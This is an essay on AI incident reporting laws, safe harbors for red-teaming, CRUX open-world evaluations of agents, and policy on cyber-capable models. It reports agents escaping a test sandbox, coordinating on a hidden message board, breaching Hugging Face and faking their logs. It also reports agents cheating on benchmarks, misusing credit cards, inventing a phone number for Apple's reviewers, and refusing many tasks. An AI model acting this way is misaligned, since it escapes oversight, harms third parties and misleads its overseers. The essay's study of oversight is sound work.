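Aviation has separate reporting channels for accidents and for mistakes. An airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident, and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if no one is hurt. A pilot who misreads an instruction can report it in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots would be less candid if they had to report their mistakes to the aviation regulator, which can take away their licenses. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

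A crash in December 1974 shows what the system is for. A TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

AI developers are in a similar position. They use similar methods and run their agents on similar software, so one company's near miss may be a warning to the others. The device rule on malfunctions would also suit AI, because it requires reports of some faults, though not all, even when no one has died.

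Other parts would transfer less easily. A doctor can examine a patient who has taken a drug, but the victim of an AI-assisted crime may never have used the AI. Developers may also replace a model within months, while a pill stays the same for years. To compare products, regulators would need usage figures as well as counts of reports, because a chatbot that generates twice as many complaints as another may be the safer of the two if it has ten times as many users. Companies have these figures but rarely publish them.

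*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert study behind SB 53, proposed a public registry of AI incidents similar to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. The legislature created a confidential registry instead.

### What the AI laws require

Under SB 53, a frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists four kinds, three of which involve actual harm: someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights and death or injury results; a catastrophic risk materializes; or a developer loses control of a model and it injures or kills someone. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially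 greater risk of catastrophe.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The European Union's AI Act uses a different one and has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring software, and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
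|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
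| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Same kinds of harm | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for companies that sign a voluntary code | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

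The EU's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems takes effect with the other rules for those systems. Its definition of an incident is much closer than SB 53's to what Narayanan and Kapoor worry about. If a hiring program illegally rejected older applicants, its provider would have to report that in Europe, but not under SB 53. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies should report within five days.

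In California, a company has to give only the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use. The Governor of California (2025) pointed out when he signed the law that members of the public can file reports too. They cannot read the reports, though, because the California Legislature exempted them from public records requests. The emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

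No official count of the reports received is available yet. The emergency office must send the legislature its first annual report on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The count may be very small. At the August hearing where she questioned companies' compliance, Bauer-Kahan also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds for a report when the law passed, Mission Local reported. If the first report contains no incidents, legislators will not know whether developers were safe or the definition of an incident was too narrow.

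### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. According to Mission Local's summary of the outside investigation, about 1,200 agents found the improvised message board and 700 joined the attack.

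The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published with its full technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | After the agents' activity disables an internal service, the security team opens an incident; its leaders do not know about the message board |
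| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| July 28 | OpenAI discloses that the agents also used accounts on other services |
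| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it did not yet know who had attacked it. The company said it had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

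OpenAI released its account in stages over five weeks. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described an escape during a single evaluation and said its own security team had noticed the activity. A week later the company added that agents had got into four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face published a 23-page account at about the same time, while OpenAI's update ran to seven bullet points. OpenAI did not reveal until August that staff had seen warning signs in May. That was probably the most useful fact for a regulator, because it showed that the company had a chance to stop the agents before they reached anyone else.

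#### Whether anyone had to report it

Three of SB 53's four triggers did not apply, since the attack injured nobody and caused no catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena analyzed the fourth in July. They found it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. The hardest requirement was to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, because stealing test answers is far from causing mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

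Sixteen days after state officials told legislators that the attack fell short of the threshold, the outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This considerably strengthens the case that the incident involved deception, but does not settle the question about catastrophe. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the law, that a company does not have to report an incident until it knows what the incident means, even though officials need the report to work that out.

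European law might have applied more broadly. OpenAI has signed the voluntary code, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public data set. But an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to release it, and the AI Act's duties generally apply to models that a company puts on the market.

A lower threshold could have required a report before the break-in. If California had required one within 15 days whenever an agent under test reached the internet without permission, the report on the May sightings would have been due by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the break-in. If the period had started on July 5, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the break-in. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, the day before OpenAI's own public disclosure.

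A report alone would not have stopped the agents, and staff who did not see why the message board mattered might have written an unremarkable one. But the people who saw the board in May and the people who led the response in July evidently did not share what they knew with each other. A company that has to report such sightings needs someone whose job is to collect them, and that person might have made the connection.

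#### Widening the definition

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, and none of the cases triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for a nationwide requirement to disclose security incidents, Fortune reports. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom of California asked for advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the state law's definition, wide enough to cover the recent cases.

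The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

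Legislators could easily overcorrect by requiring companies to report too much. Agents often cheat on tests, and OpenAI says most of these cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. If companies had to report each one within 15 days, the emergency office would spend its time on trivial cases and might overlook another incident like the message board.

Arnold and Llerena would instead ask for reports of events likely to change what officials believe about the risks: unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures. Companies could group most of these in periodic summaries. For a serious event, they would send a brief notice at once and a full account after dealing with it. An agency could revise the list of events, since surprising ones may become routine within a year. It could also investigate, because nobody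 can list all the right questions in advance.

They also want information to be shared more widely. Some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, even though national security agencies may be the ones that need it. The EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this provision, since the European AI Office may learn of a dangerous flaw before any American agency does.

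### Protecting people who look for flaws

METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission, could review only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, so their review did not cover the sightings in May. Most outside researchers get less access than this. They test the products that companies sell to everyone, and the terms of service often forbid what a tester needs to do, such as trying to make a chatbot give dangerous advice. The company can close the tester's account or, in the worst case, sue.

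Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One co-author, the film artist Reid Southen, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could closely reproduce frames from well-known films. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

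Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who test in good faith, protect users' privacy and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for this work. The technical promise is harder to keep because a company can't easily tell a researcher who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon from a criminal who asks the same thing. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that an independent reviewer could hear their appeals. Otherwise the company would decide who is acting in good faith, and it might exclude its harshest critics.

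Even when researchers are protected from lawsuits, their reports may not reach everyone who needs them. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini, who later drafted the joint statement, and other researchers found a simple way to make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Methods that work on one company's model often work on others, but AI, unlike software security, had no established body to pass the warning on to other companies.

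*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Kapoor and many of the same colleagues, proposes a standard form on which a researcher records the system and version, the steps that reproduce the flaw, and the people it could harm. Every developer would have a program to receive these forms, with a safe harbor for the researchers who submit them. A coordination center would send each report to all the companies that might share the flaw.

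Companies have accepted part of this. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its existing promise to security researchers to cover some model safety research. That year, Anthropic began paying selected outsiders to find ways around its models' safeguards. HackerOne, which runs such reward programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models responsibly.

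These promises are narrower than they sound. A company that pays people to find security holes may not welcome someone who shows that its chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. Companies can also withdraw the promises, because they are voluntary. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for a legal exemption to protect tests of AI for bias and other harms, but it declined in 2024. It did so partly because it thought the obstacle was companies' control over accounts, which copyright law could not remove.

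Both camps want this protection, but it would address the skeptics' concerns better. A safe harbor lets researchers examine products that the public can already use, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect most harm to arise. It would not have helped anyone examine the internal model that attacked Hugging Face. To learn about a model like that, a government would have to rely on the company's reports or on evaluators with access to the laboratory.

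### Harm in use or warning signs in the laboratory

People who think AI is a normal technology would learn the most from incidents in hospitals, banks and schools. An AI program that writes up doctors' notes might record the wrong dose once in 10,000 visits. Laboratory tests would probably miss this error, and no single hospital would see enough cases to notice a pattern. SB 53 would not require a report, even if a patient died, unless the death met one of the law's narrow criteria for reporting.

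Safety advocates want incidents reported before anyone is injured, because they fear a disaster that nobody could learn from. They would want to hear about a laboratory agent that hid its work from its monitors, even if it did nothing else wrong. SB 53's fourth reporting trigger was written for such cases, but its three conditions make it hard to satisfy.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to support reports from laboratories too. Their idea of resilience includes preparing for shocks such as the theft of model weights, and defenders can prepare only if someone reports the theft. In the joint statement, they also asked companies to publish safety incidents quickly. Their disagreement with safety advocates is therefore mostly about priorities, such as whether a state office with ten investigators should send them to hospitals or to AI companies.

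Skeptics and safety advocates would also interpret the reports differently. If a register contained 5,000 frauds and three laboratory escapes, a skeptic might conclude that the state should concentrate on fraud. A safety advocate would reply that the number of small incidents does not indicate how bad the worst one could be. AI forecasters could count reports of minor escapes, as astronomers count small asteroids, but they still have no theory that connects stolen test answers to a catastrophe.

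## CRUX: testing AI on real tasks to reduce uncertainty

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, but Narayanan and Kapoor also want to know what AI can do before many people use it that way. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. This follows from their rejection of risk probabilities, since a government that cannot say how likely a catastrophe is can still pay to learn more. They want policymakers to take an active part in reducing uncertainty instead of leaving it to experts.

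The skeptics propose several ways for governments to reduce uncertainty about AI. Governments can fund research, including "adversarial collaborations", in which people who disagree design a study together. They can monitor how people use AI and how it fails, through the disclosure and reporting rules that both camps support. They can also tell researchers what evidence would help them make decisions. For example, several official bodies have said they want to know an open-weight model's "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. Researchers can then compare novices using the model with novices using only the web.

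The last proposal is to judge a policy partly by the evidence it would produce. This does not always support the policies the skeptics prefer. Open-weight models let outside researchers study AI risks, but a company can more easily monitor how people use a model that it keeps on its own servers.

Evidence can be useful even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, the two camps judge it differently and may never agree. For example, a bank that learns that AI can imitate its customers' voices can change its security checks whatever its managers think about superintelligence.

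### Why benchmarks can mislead in both directions

Most evidence about AI's abilities comes from benchmarks, which a computer can usually grade. The 2025 essay gives the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can prepare a court filing, where good lawyers may disagree about strategy.

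In April 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 collaborators launched CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, to test AI on long, messy, real tasks. The group includes Helen Toner, lead author of the CSET workshop report, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Its members' expectations about AI vary, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI 2027 group took part in conversations that informed the project.

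In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain why benchmarks can overstate ability. A benchmark needs precise instructions and automatic marking, and so does the kind of training that has improved models fastest. Developers can therefore train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test. The model may then do worse in a real office, where instructions are vague and nobody has prepared the files. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass a leading benchmark's automatic tests.

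Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent that could do a job may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. Cost can also keep benchmarks from showing what an agent can do. Nicholas Carlini, who drafted the joint statement, spent about $20,000 having Claude build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Nobody could afford to spend that much on each of several hundred benchmark tasks.

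An average score may also be the wrong measure. If an agent can carry out a particular cyberattack one time in fifty, a criminal can keep running it until the attack works, even though its 2% score looks harmless.

Kapoor and colleagues call their alternative an open-world evaluation and give five loose criteria for it. The table applies them to the first CRUX experiment.

| Criterion | Question | The first experiment |
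|---|---|---|
| Openness | Does the agent work in the real world, not a sealed test environment? | It used Apple's actual App Store |
| Length | Would the task take a person days or weeks? | Publishing an app typically takes several days |
| Number of tasks | Is there only one task, or a few? | One |
| Human help | Can people step in if the agent gets stuck? | Yes, and the team recorded each time they did |
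| Method | Do the evaluators mainly study the agent's logs instead of calculating an average? | Yes |

A test does not have to meet all five. Carlini's compiler project counts even though the agents worked in a sealed environment, because it was a single long task that he assessed in detail.

### Publishing an iPhone app

The CRUX team asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They chose a simple app because they were more interested in the paperwork than in the agent's programming. To publish an app, a developer has to obtain digital certificates, post a privacy policy on a public web page, answer questionnaires about legal compliance, and satisfy Apple's reviewers.

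The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model operate a computer for long periods. The team gave it a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. They told it this was a test and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. They thought a capable model would probably guess it was being tested anyway, and an agent can't fake the ability to publish an app.

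In 45 minutes the agent wrote an app for breathing exercises, posted a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

The agent made two errors. It forgot where to find the credentials for the Apple account, and a person had to help. It also gave Apple's reviewers an invented phone number instead of asking the team for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team noticed the false number only in a later round of checking. The app works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

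The team intervened five times but counted only the help with the credentials as avoidable. The other four resulted from Apple's rules or problems with the test itself. For example, Apple deliberately stops software from approving certain security prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart.

The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had made a decision. Over ten days that is 2,880 checks, at about 34 cents each. Two checks a day would have cost about $7 and brought the total to roughly $32. At that price a spammer could submit a thousand apps for $32,000, plus the $50 and eight hours of work the team needed to set up the agent.

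Four weeks before publishing, the team warned Apple's product security staff that spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. The warning is a small example of the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor want. The agent still needed some help, so Apple had a chance to prepare before the method became easy. The experiment did not test whether an agent could deal with a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the app.

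### Ability and reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow partly because AI can often do a task once but not reliably, a gap they have studied directly. A hospital, for example, would care if an agent invented phone numbers, even though a spammer may not.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they wrote with colleagues, borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation, where failures can kill. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail, and safety depends on how bad the consequences are when it does.

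An average score can hide all four. Suppose two agents each score 60% on a set of 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 60 tasks and fails the other 40. The second has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If each agent tries every task five times, the first will succeed all five times on 60 tasks, but the second will do so on only about 8 (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). An employer could learn which tasks to give the first agent but would have to check everything the second one did.

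Kapoor and colleagues report that agents' average accuracy has improved drastically, but their reliability has improved much more slowly. This supports the normal technology thesis, because firms that must check every result will save less by using AI. It also gives safety advocates reason to worry, because a company under competitive pressure might use an unreliable agent anyway.

Studying the logs can reveal failures that don't show up in a score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Narayanan (2025) and his collaborators ran 21,730 tests of agents built on nine models. The logs showed that some agents looked up the benchmark online instead of solving the problem, and some misused credit cards while booking flights. Having a model reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most comparisons.

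Reliability was still a problem in November 2026. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a new set of 100 everyday tasks involving emails, receipts, calendars and spreadsheets. On average, even agents built on the leading models failed to fully complete four in ten tasks. Some of those failures may be small, since an agent that gets one part of ten wrong has not fully completed the task.

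### Can agents do AI research?

CRUX's second experiment, published in August 2026, tested how well AI agents do AI research, the ability that recursive self-improvement depends on. In most earlier tests, agents had to improve a number that a computer could check, such as how quickly a model trains. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no such number.

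They call their method a shadow evaluation. They took the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, had an agent investigate it, and asked the paper's authors to review the result. The agent could not find the answer online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

Other researchers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but Kirgis and colleagues consider this a weak test. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that are accepted.

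One of the two questions was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments.

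The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. For the alarm, the agent tried several signals from inside the model. When none of them worked well, it concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts do not show that every such signal would fail.

Both agents gave up too early on their better ideas. The one studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents' AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious problems, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

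The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired faulty computer setups and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not fix. The team also found no significant cheating. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

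To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, the team repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own program for running agents. This agent found a more realistic dataset but made many of the same mistakes. It also managed its budget badly, though in a different way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began testing its main idea on a larger scale.

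#### What this means for recursive self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents will speed up work with a checkable goal, such as making models cheaper to run, but that this alone will not cause explosive progress. They accept that nobody knows how much of the work of improving AI is open-ended. If most of it is raising measurable scores, agents could transform the field even if they never write a good paper.

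Their result also provides little evidence about how people and agents perform together. METR later estimated that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in pace. That could be true even if agents lack judgment, because a good researcher can choose the question and let agents do the engineering.

One finding suggests the weakness might not last. The agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the same complaints as the human experts. If AI can tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train models to do research, much as they use automatic tests to train models to program. Kirgis and colleagues point out this possibility but caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

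The experiment is also quickly becoming outdated. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since August, and Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A long proof presumably requires many changes of approach, which the CRUX agents handled badly. The proof is still consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, because a computer can check a proof but cannot yet check whether a research question was worth asking.

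### Is one test enough?

Each open-world evaluation is a sample of one. Kapoor and colleagues argue that one is enough because they want to know what is possible, and one published app shows that an agent can publish an app. This is convincing when the agent succeeds, but two failed papers can't show that no agent can do research. The method is therefore more useful for warning that AI can do something than for reassuring people that it can't. Repeating one task with another company's model made the failure more credible, but the team still studied only two questions.

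Human help makes the results harder to interpret. In an experiment by another CRUX member, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, and his collaborators, two coding agents tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed on their own and produced solutions that cheated. One succeeded with human guidance, but it is hard to tell how much the agent contributed. Kapoor and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what help to allow and recording all of it. In the research experiment, the team gave the agents an extra day and told them to rewrite their unreadable drafts. This help could only have improved the papers, so it makes the rejections more convincing.

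Nobody can repeat these experiments exactly, because Apple may change its review process and a later agent may find the published account of the first attempt online. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method is not useful for ranking models and say it should complement benchmarks. They publish agents' logs so that other researchers can look for mistakes, but the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too many for anyone to read. For one of the research tasks, they had to withhold the detailed logs because the original paper was still unpublished.

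The evaluators' views could also affect the results. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near, and they chose the questions and interpreted the logs. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and report where their collaborators disagreed. For example, some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had become stuck on an early conclusion.

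Narayanan and Kapoor now want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team. This would probably add more to the project's credibility than a larger sample would. Safety advocates would find it harder to dismiss an agent's failure if one of them had helped design the test and agreed beforehand that it was fair.

### Whether the results can change anyone's mind

The two rejections should change each camp's view only slightly, because both expected the agents to fail. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose today's agents had an 80% chance of failing both tasks if agents were going to automate AI research within two years, and a 95% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a safety advocate who thought automation 60% likely should lower that to 56%, and a skeptic who thought it 5% likely should lower it to 4%.

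If the reviewers had accepted at least one paper, that would have been much stronger evidence, moving the advocate to 86% and the skeptic to 17% under the same assumptions. By the same logic, the engineering may be the experiment's most informative result, because most of the collaborators had expected the agents to fail at it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that the deployment of strong AGI within ten years would defeat their thesis, and that recursive self-improvement would count against it. Their account of the research experiment adds an earlier sign, which is that the obstacles to fully automated research turn out to be easy to remove. In that case, they would expect "dramatic returns" from better AI. An accepted paper would be evidence against their thesis but would not refute it, because they also list obstacles that might remain after agents learn to do good research, such as a shortage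 of computing power or the need for data from real-world experiments.

The AI 2027 group revises its forecasts in response to measurements of speed, as it did after METR's report. A shadow evaluation measures what agents can do alone on a given date, so it would affect these forecasts mainly if CRUX repeated it often enough to show a trend. CRUX planned to run a new experiment every month or two, but the second came four months after the first, and studying its logs took more than a hundred hours.

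Some safety advocates can want precautions without being confident in a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, writes that superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds, "We also might not." Someone that uncertain could accept everything CRUX found and still want companies to slow down.

The joint statement promised metrics for following the dispute, but CRUX does not supply them. Neither of its experiments specified in advance which results would favor which side. The two sides could do this fairly easily with shadow evaluations. Before the next round, for instance, Kapoor and Kokotajlo could each write down how many of ten AI-written papers they expect experts to accept in 2027, and what they would conclude if they were wrong.

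### What government testers can add

Some staff at the UK AI Security Institute suggested the idea behind CRUX's shadow evaluations. Two of them had worked on the original personality study, and they helped set up the agent's test and review its paper. The institute's staff presumably don't all share Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations, so the institute also lets people with different views work on the same evidence.

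Independent researchers have trouble testing the strongest models. CRUX could not use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for its research experiment because the company had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes similar difficulties for other testers. In one test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of them and sometimes handed the work to an older model partway through. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official reasoning tests because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed its secret questions.

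A government body could ask for a version without these limits, or for a model that the company uses only internally. Safety advocates have more reason to want this, because they fear abilities that emerge before a model is released. If officials found that an internal model could do AI research on its own, they could alert ministers even if the details were too dangerous to publish.

Skeptics need test results to be published more than safety advocates do. They want governments to justify restrictions with evidence that companies and citizens can examine, and they want hospitals, banks and app stores to prepare for new abilities. Secret tests don't help much with either. In June 2026 the US government told its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #172*. This hurts safety advocates too, because they cannot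 use unpublished results to persuade a legislature. If officials had run the app experiment under such an order, they could still have warned Apple privately, but other app stores might not have learned that they needed to prepare.

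## Cyber-capable models: restrict access or equip defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Because of this ability, the company did not release it to the public and offered it only to organizations that build or maintain important software. Two months later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two newer models. Safety advocates and skeptics both want society to be ready for AI-assisted cyberattacks, but they disagree about whether restricting access to such models helps.

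### Why Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licenses or bans on open-weight models. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments cannot enforce it for long. Many organizations publish their code, data and training methods, and a rich state can easily afford to train a leading model. Criminals would ignore a licensing law. Because the cost of training keeps falling, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centers, and nearly every country would have to take part.

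They also think nonproliferation makes society fragile. If a country relies on keeping a model secret, a single theft defeats the policy, and its hospitals and banks may have done little to prepare. When there are fewer models, each has more customers, so one flaw can expose all of them. In the 2000s, self-spreading programs called worms infected huge numbers of computers because so many people used Microsoft Windows. If only a few companies have the best models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to make them safer.

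Shared flaws can also arise without any restriction. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, Matthews (2026) reports that a security firm found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a free standard that anyone can use to connect AI assistants to other systems. The protocol's popularity is part of the problem. Developers had fixed the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of the others remained open.

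Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training models to refuse dangerous requests will prevent much misuse, because a model usually has no information about how its answer will be used. They would put the main defenses where attacks arrive. For example, they recommend countering fraudulent emails with better filters, safer browsers and staff training.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that automated bug-finding helps defenders more than attackers. A software company can search its own code and fix what it finds before anyone else looks. Google has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. If developers made models useless for this work, defenders would lose the help, while determined attackers could train their own models. But Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes",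 so evidence of such a change could alter their conclusion.

### The case for buying time

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang made a prominent case for restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare the most dangerous AI abilities to the materials for weapons of mass destruction. To keep these abilities from terrorists and rogue states, they propose that governments track advanced chips, that developers guard their models' weights against theft, and that safeguards stop customers from using the models in attacks. They rely mainly on deterrence to manage rivalry between the great powers.

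This makes their proposal easier to enforce than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A terrorist group can't build a large data center, even if China can. But the group can download a model, so the proposal fails once anyone publishes the weights of a dangerous enough model.

Helen Toner, the CSET workshop report's lead author, took a position between the two in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that once one developer has reached a new ability, others can reach it at rapidly falling cost, so no restriction will keep it rare. She calls the delay before it becomes cheap and common an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare. On this view, restricting a model for six months is nearly worthless unless hospitals, for example, spend those months fixing their systems.

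Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* makes a similar case for preserving the American lead over China. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights and have lax safety standards, so the lead gives the United States time to guard against every potential attacker, even if the Chinese government means no harm. Mowshowitz goes further in *AI #165*, writing that export controls would be the right policy even if AI were a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor allow "limited exceptions" to their case against nonproliferation and have described the chip controls as modest. So the two camps disagree more about who may use a finished model than about chips.

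### The marginal risk test

Open-weight models are the hardest to restrict. Over eight months in 2026, Anthropic found and disrupted operations in which people tried to use Claude maliciously, according to its *Security* page. Nobody can monitor for misuse this way when criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains how to assess an open model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Much of the earlier misuse research reviewed in the paper did not assess this added risk.

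Their test has six steps. An official applying it to criminals who attack hospitals would specify the threat, estimate how often such attacks succeed without the open model, and list the defenses hospitals already have. The official would then gather evidence of how much the model adds to the risk and judge how easily hospitals could defend against that added risk. Finally, the official would state the assumptions and uncertainties, such as whether the test networks resemble real ones.

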